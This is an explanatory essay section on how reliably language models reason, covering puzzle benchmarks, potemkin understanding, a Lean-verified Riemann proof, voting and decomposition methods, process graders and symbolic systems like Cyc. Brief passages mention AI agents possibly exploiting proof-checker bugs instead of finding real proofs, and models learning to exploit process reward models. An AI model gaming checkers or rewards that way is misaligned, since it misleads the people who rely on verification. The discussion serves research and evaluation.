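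Models receive the puzzle grids as tables of numbers, and the number for each colour is arbitrary. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit every example, but Gemini gave the wrong grid on the test. Another puzzle asked for the middle colour in a row. Claude proposed taking the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers, an unintended rule that still produced the right grid.

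| Solver | Right grids, given numbers | Right grids, given pictures | Right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% |

The models could run Python programs in these tests. The last column covers only the tasks they received as numbers. o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it reached many more of its right answers through rules the designers hadn't intended.

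The human figure is uncertain because, for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers also relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than 20 points. People also saw the tasks as pictures, and they might have found numerical shortcuts too if they had received tables of numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this. They dispute the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, and the shortcuts do undermine that inference.

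When the tasks were presented as images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. These models often recognised the rule but failed to apply it, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

The stated rules may not be the ones the models used. The researchers found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, but Claude's account of carrying the 1 also matches its sums, even though it adds by a different method. The stated rules also varied between attempts. When each model did 48 of the tasks three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so one bad rule doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

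*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tested whether models had found rules that work in general. It used a program to generate new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of ConceptARC's three. The best open model tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If every puzzle had been equally hard, a model with 63% accuracy would have got all ten right on about 1% of them. So the models had evidently found a dependable rule for some puzzles. For others, they had either a rule that worked only sometimes or a good rule that they applied unreliably.

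Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of puzzles clustered by operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles' rules and layouts differed a lot. This is evidence against the view that models only match surface patterns. But the clusters followed the operations more than the designers' spatial concepts, so the models may have real abstractions that differ from the ones people would use.

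### Definitions that models can't apply

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption may fail for language models. Let f* be the correct way to sort examples into those that fit a concept and those that don't, and let F be the set of all the ways in which people might sort them. A keystone is a smallest set of questions, S, such that

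if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write wrong haikus. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways people don't, in which case it can pass the exam and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

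"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. 94.2% of their definitions were judged correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined by classifying examples, writing new ones under set constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

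After giving a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 27% of the examples, which the paper reports as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. A chain of thought didn't clearly help. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, a model not trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 had a lower potemkin rate on classification (0.47 against 0.57) but a higher one on editing (0.52 against 0.36).

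The study's main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But economics students can often recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. In the psychology tasks, models had to match experts' judgements of Reddit posts, and sensible people may judge those posts differently. Rhymes and syllables pose a separate problem, because they depend on sound and a model receives only tokens.

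The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found it helped only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time would pass that test in about 35% of cases, so the result partly reflects ordinary unreliability.

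A second, automated method has the same difficulty. A model writes questions, answers them, and then grades its own answers, and any disagreement with the expected grade counts as a misunderstanding. The models disagreed about 31% of the time. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. A person who knew exactly what third cousins are could easily make the same mistake.

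Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept. They asked each model to produce an example of a concept and later asked it whether the example fitted. On an incoherence scale where 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, but the other seven models scored below 0.2. Most of the models therefore seem to have been consistently wrong. Claude 3.5 was also the best of the original seven models at writing and editing examples, so incoherence and failure to apply a concept aren't closely correlated.

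The study establishes that these models' good definitions of a concept were weak evidence that they could apply it. This is a reason to test models on applications, and it supports the claim about understanding more directly than failures on long puzzles do. But the models are now old, and GPT-6.2 Astra's near-perfect results on elementary text questions suggest that the failure rates would be lower today.

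### From failed olympiad proofs to research theorems

A mathematical proof must justify its conclusion, and a gap in the argument makes it invalid. In early 2025, reasoning models did well in competitions that check only a final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of them on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and most of the others earned less than 5%. The models had learned to find answers much better than to justify them, as one would expect if training rewarded only the answer.

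The gap closed quickly. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires written proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) study whether language models can grade such proofs. Other systems avoided the grading problem by writing proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically. One of these systems, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a competition for university students, according to a timeline from Lean.

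By the autumn of 2026, language models were proving research theorems. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company had formalized the whole result in the proof assistant Lean. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Mathematicians can no longer treat a failure to write rigorous proofs as a general limit of language models.

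### What Lean established about the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper.

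Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to judge such a release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered his four questions within a day:

1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it there.
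2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n of 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A specialist would notice this at once, but other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of the theorem depends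 on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

A Lean file can also prove less than a reader assumes. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily believe that the main theorem had been checked.

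The fourth question had become more pressing because AI models had got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug when it couldn't find a real proof, although he hasn't seen one do so without being told to. A checker he had just written, which comes with its own proof of correctness, was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

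After these checks, a mathematician has to trust only the statement and a few fairly small programs, not Claude. If a model made an error in one line per million, its chance of writing 17 million lines without an error would be about 1 in 24 million by the pⁿ formula. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model can keep trying until it finds valid ones, and the proof's length is no longer a reason to doubt it.

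*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a human-written proof released on the same day, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that a colleague had been reading for months. Within about eight hours of its going online, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The proof that nobody had read was about as certain as mathematics gets, unlike Masullo's readable argument, which was now in doubt.

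A Lean check also doesn't verify an accompanying explanation. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. This resembles an unfaithful self-explanation, in that the conclusion is sound and the text may be plausible, but Lean checked a different argument. A mathematician would have to verify the written proof separately.

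### What a mathematician still wants

A formal proof can be long without being obscure. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that it follows an account of Andrew Wiles's proof from 1995. Specialists already understood that argument, so they know what the code is doing. There was no such account for the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also suspected that most of the material was unnecessary. The Lean code would fill about 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page, far more than any group could read. Even a much shorter Lean version wouldn't show readers which steps contain the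 new ideas.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). The most digested was a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which had a human-readable paper as well as Lean code. The least digested was the Riemann proof. Tao (2026) had explained in September why this matters. He wrote that the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasts or climate models. The problem was valuable largely as a source of further advances, and an AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

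A good explanation identifies the few ideas a proof depends on and shows why they work where earlier attempts failed. It lets a reader judge which assumptions could be weaker and which other problems the same method might solve. Lean's acceptance of a proof provides none of this information, and its output is the same whether the proof opens up a new field or checks a million cases.

People can sometimes recover the ideas behind a proof quite quickly. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. She worked with GPT-6 Astra and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Within weeks of the release, she was explaining the proof in a two-hour talk. A proof that people do not yet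 understand may therefore be a temporary problem, at least in fields with enough experts who want to understand it.

### A conference that asks authors to explain

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks for evidence that authors understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and a conference gains little from speakers who can't answer basic questions. The committee was also worried about the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each had about 800, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

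For STOC 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. Every paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one visible human author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The committee describes the rules as experiments.

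A video is an imperfect test of understanding because an author could learn a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The committee is assuming that someone who explains an idea well can also use it, which Mancoridis and colleagues questioned for models. The assumption is more reasonable for people, though less so when AI helps them prepare. A short live discussion would be harder to fake, but with 1,665 papers it would take far more of the reviewers' time.

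### Whether human understanding is part of intelligence

In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, describes a view now common among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal of human understanding. When people wrote all the proofs, finding one usually meant understanding something new. Machines can now produce proofs that nobody understands, so Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. On this view, a system that proves theorems without explaining them does only part of a mathematician's job.

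In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, by contrast, Hales (2026) cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. He has personal reasons to care about this, since referees spent years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and still couldn't fully certify it, so he led a project to check it formally. Someone who shares his priority can regard the Riemann proof as a complete success and its explanation as a useful service that others may provide later.

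Both positions are about what mathematics is for, and neither settles what intelligence requires. If an audience can't follow an argument, that isn't evidence that its author lacks intelligence. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with theorems but included few proofs, and although other mathematicians took decades to work out why many of the theorems were true, nobody concluded that he was unintelligent. If general intelligence is the ability to solve problems, the Riemann proof counts fully towards it, whether or not anyone reads the code.

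But explaining is also an ability. A good teacher has to know which ideas matter and what a particular listener is missing, and people can do this to some degree in every subject they know well. Hassabis's definition covers all human cognitive abilities, so a system that couldn't explain what it knows wouldn't meet it. The lack of a paper with the Riemann proof doesn't show that Claude can't explain, since Alpöge chose to publish only the code, and Moshkovitz found another model useful for understanding a proof.

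Whether the prover understands the proof is a separate question, which people can investigate without reading it. In Beger and colleagues' puzzles, a rule that captures the right concept keeps working when the details change, and a prover's understanding could be tested similarly. If Claude can use the ideas in the Riemann proof to solve problems that resisted other methods, that would be good evidence of understanding. The case would be much weaker if each new theorem needs another enormous search that reuses nothing from the previous one, however many theorems Lean verifies.

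## Methods that make multi-step reasoning more reliable

Developers can make multi-step reasoning more reliable by combining several attempts, splitting a task into smaller pieces, training a model on its individual steps, or handing some of the work to other software. All of these methods need a signal that separates right steps from wrong ones, but they differ in where that signal comes from and which mistakes it misses.

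### Voting among several attempts

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is the easiest signal of reliability to obtain. A program asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling, and takes the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. It raised accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems by 17.9 percentage points without further training, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025).

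Suppose a model gets a step right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The majority of five votes is then right with probability

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 99.1%

By the pⁿ formula, this raises the chance of success over 100 steps from about 0.003% to about 42%. The gain requires a vote at every step. Voting only among finished solutions would not help, because only about one in 38,000 would be free of errors.

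The gain from voting disappears if the votes are wrong in the same way. In the table below, the model still gets 90% of steps right on average, but on some steps every vote is the same wrong answer.

| Steps on which every vote is wrong | Success over 100 steps with five votes | Success with unlimited votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 19% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
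| 10% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Language models share many mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, so combining votes from better models may help less.

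A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how quickly extra votes lose their value. If N voters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their results is ρ, the share of right votes varies as much as it would with

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. However large N becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.464 among 15 models on a mix of standard benchmarks. By this formula, the 15 models were worth about two independent voters.

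Voting can do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the vote counted weak and strong models equally, and a user has to find out which model is best. Weak models do less harm to a vote when they make different mistakes, but here the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

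Choosing one answer from those given by several models cannot help on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Errors therefore seem more concentrated on a few problems than the pairwise correlations imply, although 17 is a small number of cases, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

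Choosing voters that differ from one another helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the reduction was usually small, such as 0.9 per 100 questions on a broad test of knowledge. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam. There the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right, so they had mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer.

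### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined voting with extreme decomposition. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in Apple's study had failed at around eight discs. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, and gave it one move at a time:

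1. The program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. It asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. If the reply is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, the program discards it and asks again.
3. Every other reply counts as a vote for its exact move and position. The program keeps asking until one candidate is three votes ahead of all the others.
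4. The next call receives only the winning move and position, with no record of how the model found them.

If a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, and the program requires a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, accepting the first reply at every step would almost certainly fail to complete the puzzle. Requiring the chosen reply to lead by two votes would give a 35% chance of success, and requiring a three-vote lead would give a 99.9% chance. A puzzle with a billion moves would need a four-vote lead for a 99.9% chance, because the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

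The cost also grows manageably. For s steps, the expected number of calls is about

s × k / (v(2p − 1))

where v is the share of replies that pass the length and format checks. The 20-disc puzzle therefore took a little over three million calls. Splitting the work into single moves keeps the cost down, because two replies that each contain many moves rarely match exactly. At 90% step accuracy, giving each call 100 moves would make the task tens of thousands of times more expensive.

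The rule for discarding replies matters because errors in long replies clustered on particular steps. Replies of over 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, but they were so rare that they hardly affected the average error rate. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, the first two votes should both be wrong on about one step in the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they kept long replies and used a program to repair bad formatting. In one long reply, the model tried to move disc 2 while disc 1 was on top of it, then went back and forth about the rules until it ran out of space.

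Even with the rule in place, one step took 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's discs from bottom to top, and some replies treated the bottom disc, number 14, as the top one. The right answer eventually won the vote, but if slightly more than half of the replies had contained this error, the whole run would have failed.

The Tower of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model never had to plan. The strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every other turn and, in between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Later steps depend only on the position of the discs, so the program can safely discard the history. Each position has exactly one right move under the strategy, which lets the program count votes by exact match. The steps are about equally hard, and the researchers could estimate the error rate beforehand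 because they knew the right answer at every step.

Most long projects lack these features. Two good paragraphs of a report rarely match word for word, and a programmer who discards a project's history may repeat a failed approach. Cognizant acknowledges in its own summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), that MAKER performs "flawless execution of a known plan". In a preliminary experiment, a more general version of MAKER split up multiplication problems itself, voting on how to split them as well as on the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. This is a step towards planning, though multiplication also has a textbook procedure.

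The result from Meyerson and colleagues is a good answer to LeCun's argument about long chains. It shows that an unreliable model can carry out a million dependent steps if its errors are mostly independent and something catches them at each step. As they acknowledge, an ordinary program could do the same task with far less computation.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

MAKER is weak on puzzles where some steps are much harder than others. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces face each other across one empty square and must swap sides. With 13 pieces of each colour, this takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini handled most moves almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time. When it failed, it usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, dropping one piece from a long row of identical ones.

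Voting makes a step less reliable when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, MAKER's rule picks the right one 23% of the time when it requires a lead of three votes, and 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten. The next call receives only the winning position, so it cannot detect the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

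The LEAD method gives the model a little more context. The program first asks the model for several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the move it contains at the current step, and voting continues until one move leads by three votes.

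This works because a step that is hard when the model starts there can be easier when it starts a move or two earlier. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With isolated steps, o4-mini failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces of each colour. With LEAD, it solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, but only 56% with 12. Removing only the overlap between sequences reduced success with 13 to zero.

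With o4-mini, LEAD used about 7 million tokens for a 195-move solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on isolated steps. LEAD can also miss a mistake that all the initial predictions share, because it looks ahead only when they disagree. It missed such mistakes so often on the largest puzzles that the researchers had to raise the number of initial predictions to 70.

Decomposition therefore involves a trade-off. A long history can lead a model to repeat its mistakes, as in the running-sum experiments described earlier, but a model with no history can't detect earlier errors. The best amount of context depends on the task and the model. Different steps of Checkers Jumping were hard for different models, so combining models might help more on this puzzle than it does on exam questions, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

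### Training on individual steps

Voting and decomposition leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model to take better steps, which requires a way to grade them. An outcome grader checks only the final answer, so it gives full marks to the earlier museum solution that treats 85 minutes as 1 hour 45 but still correctly answers "No". A process grader marks the first line of that solution wrong and the rest right, since each later line follows from the ones before it.

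*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known origin of process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. The researchers paid people to label individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained models to predict the labels. To compare step labels fairly with labels on whole solutions, they then trained graders on identical solutions and changed only the labels. A large grader, rather than people, supplied both kinds. Graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on whole-solution labels, however much data they had. Graders trained on labels that came only from checking the final answer did worst, partly because those labels gave credit to solutions that reached a right answer by wrong reasoning.

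Labelling steps by hand is slow and requires experts, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method, in which a model completes an unfinished solution many times and the latest step is scored by the share of completions that reach the right answer. This costs less than expert labelling but, like outcome grading, can give a high score to a wrong step. Nearly every completion of the faulty museum solution would end in the correct answer, "No", so the line with the wrong journey time would score close to 1.

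Two methods from autumn 2026 take different routes:

- *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to produce the step labels, then trains a grader that reads only ordinary language. The labels have a firmer basis than a model's opinion, and the finished grader can read proofs that nobody has formalized.
- *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a grader judge each step and then predict whether the whole solution is right, but rewards only the prediction. If careful checking of the steps leads to better predictions, training should favour it. On problems like the museum one, where bad steps often end in a right answer, the reward would push the grader the wrong way.

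A model trained with a process reward model can learn to exploit it, which is why DeepSeek avoided learned graders in training R1-Zero. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a choice between outcome rewards, which are reliable but give little information about where a solution went wrong, and step rewards, which are informative but may be biased. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can also make training unstable and chains of thought needlessly long, as one would expect if a model is rewarded for every acceptable line.

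Graders may also fail on problems harder than those they learned from. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models did poorly on problems outside two standard mathematics datasets, and worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. This is a serious limitation because developers most need graders for problems that people can't easily grade.

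*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned grader with fixed rules that a program checks at each step. In the museum problem, a rule could require the second step to produce a time of day. Persuasive wording can't get a step past such a rule, but the rule would miss a forgotten clock change, because 11:05 and 12:05 are both times of day.

### Checks by other software

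Programs that run code or verify proofs provide stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among sampled answers or a learned grader, because they don't share the model's biases. But each program checks something narrower than overall correctness.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool does | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-checker | A final answer | Compares it with a stored answer | The reasoning is wrong, or the checker misreads the format |
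| Code interpreter | A program, perhaps with tests | Runs it exactly as written | The program solves a different problem, or the tests miss a fault |
| Proof assistant | A formal statement and a proof | Verifies every step | The statement doesn't mean what its reader thinks |
| Logic engine | Facts, rules and a question in a formal language | Derives the answer | A fact or rule is false or mistranslated |

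A perfect checker can make a model reliable on problems it solves only occasionally. If a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, which the checker will find. Lean can serve as the checker for formal proofs because it rejects invalid steps.

An imperfect checker is much less useful than a perfect one, especially on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 10% of attempts, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right on one attempt in 1,000, about 91% of them are wrong, because the model produces far more wrong answers for each right one.

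Even simple answer-checkers make such mistakes. The Chinese company Skywork compared four programs that mark mathematics answers and found that two had higher rates of both false acceptances and false rejections than the others (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025). Math-Verify, another checker that Skywork examined, could also misjudge unusual notation or a problem with several answers. A developer who uses a faulty checker in training will reward some wrong answers and penalise some right ones.

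### How Cyc derives an answer

Cyc is the most ambitious attempt to build a system that reasons entirely by explicit steps. Its developers spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of rules by hand. Lenat and Marcus show how it would handle the common-sense question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

Cyc first translates the situation and the question into logic. It then assumes the opposite of what it wants to establish, namely that the person isn't smiling, and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction. The argument goes roughly like this:

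1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves this daughter.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has walked.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

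The steps in Cyc's reasoning also serve as its explanation. Cyc records where each fact and rule came from, as Lenat and Marcus require of a trustworthy AI.

A traceable argument can still have a false conclusion, because rules such as "people love their children" have exceptions. If an argument depended on six rules that each held in 95% of cases, with independent exceptions, all six would hold only 74% of the time. Logic prevents mistakes in combining premises, but uncertainty in the premises still accumulates over a long chain. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc will conclude that Fred from Vitoria probably does too.

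Speed was the main difficulty. Many symbolic systems store knowledge in a simple form, such as a network of links between things, which a computer can search quickly. Such a network has no good way to express "Putin wants the U.S. to be worried that China will blockade Taiwan", which describes a wish about a worry about a possible event. Cyc uses higher-order logic, which can express it, but the more a logic can express, the harder it is to search for proofs. Even in first-order logic, no program can decide for every statement whether it follows from a set of rules, so a search may never end.

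Cyc's developers got around this by storing the same knowledge in several forms and writing a fast, specialised reasoner for each common kind of problem. They had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. For example, one reasoner determines whether Austin is in the Milky Way by checking a precomputed list of everything that contains Austin, instead of following the chain from city to state to country and beyond. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc also kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the team switched it off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

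Cyc doesn't have a fast general method for reasoning in an expressive logic, and Lenat and Marcus think that one probably doesn't exist. It is fast on problems similar to those its developers prepared it for. When it was too slow in a new field, the developers asked experts how they avoided the long derivation, then wrote another reasoner. This is a sensible way to build a product, but much of Cyc's generality came from the people who kept extending it.

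### Combining language models with logic

Combining a language model with a logic engine can provide both the breadth that Cyc lacks and traceable reasoning steps. Tudor and colleagues propose a simpler system than Cyc, built on the open-source engine s(CASP). A language model translates a user's words into logical statements, s(CASP) derives an answer, and the model translates the answer back into ordinary language. The engine works backwards from the question, so its record of the derivation contains only the facts and rules that support the answer. Researchers have used s(CASP) in chatbots and in a system that advises doctors on heart failure.

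Translation is the weak point. If a model translated "clocks at the destination run one hour ahead" with the wrong sign, the engine would calculate that the museum visitor reaches the door at 10:25 and conclude that she can get in. Every step would be valid and the explanation would be faithful, but the answer would be wrong. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. The result looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object. Today's models translate much better, though rarer mistakes of this kind would also be harder to notice.

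The two kinds of system can also divide the work differently. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical software found correlations between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc then searched for a chain of biological causes that could explain each one. A powerful enough search might also find an explanation for a spurious correlation, but these chains implied other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that the researchers could check for in patients' records.

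### Who gets the credit

In MAKER, GPT-4.1-mini chose each move correctly about 999 times in 1,000, while people supplied the strategy, the division into steps, the voting rule and the limit on response length. If general intelligence is a property of the model alone, the million error-free moves provide little evidence about it, because MAKER did not make the model itself more intelligent.

But excluding all outside help when judging intelligence would be odd. People use paper, calculators and colleagues, and an accountant isn't considered less intelligent for using a spreadsheet. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, so a customer has no reason to care which part of the system prevented the mistakes. Hassabis's definition is more demanding because it concerns the range of things a system can do, and a support system built for one puzzle doesn't widen that range.

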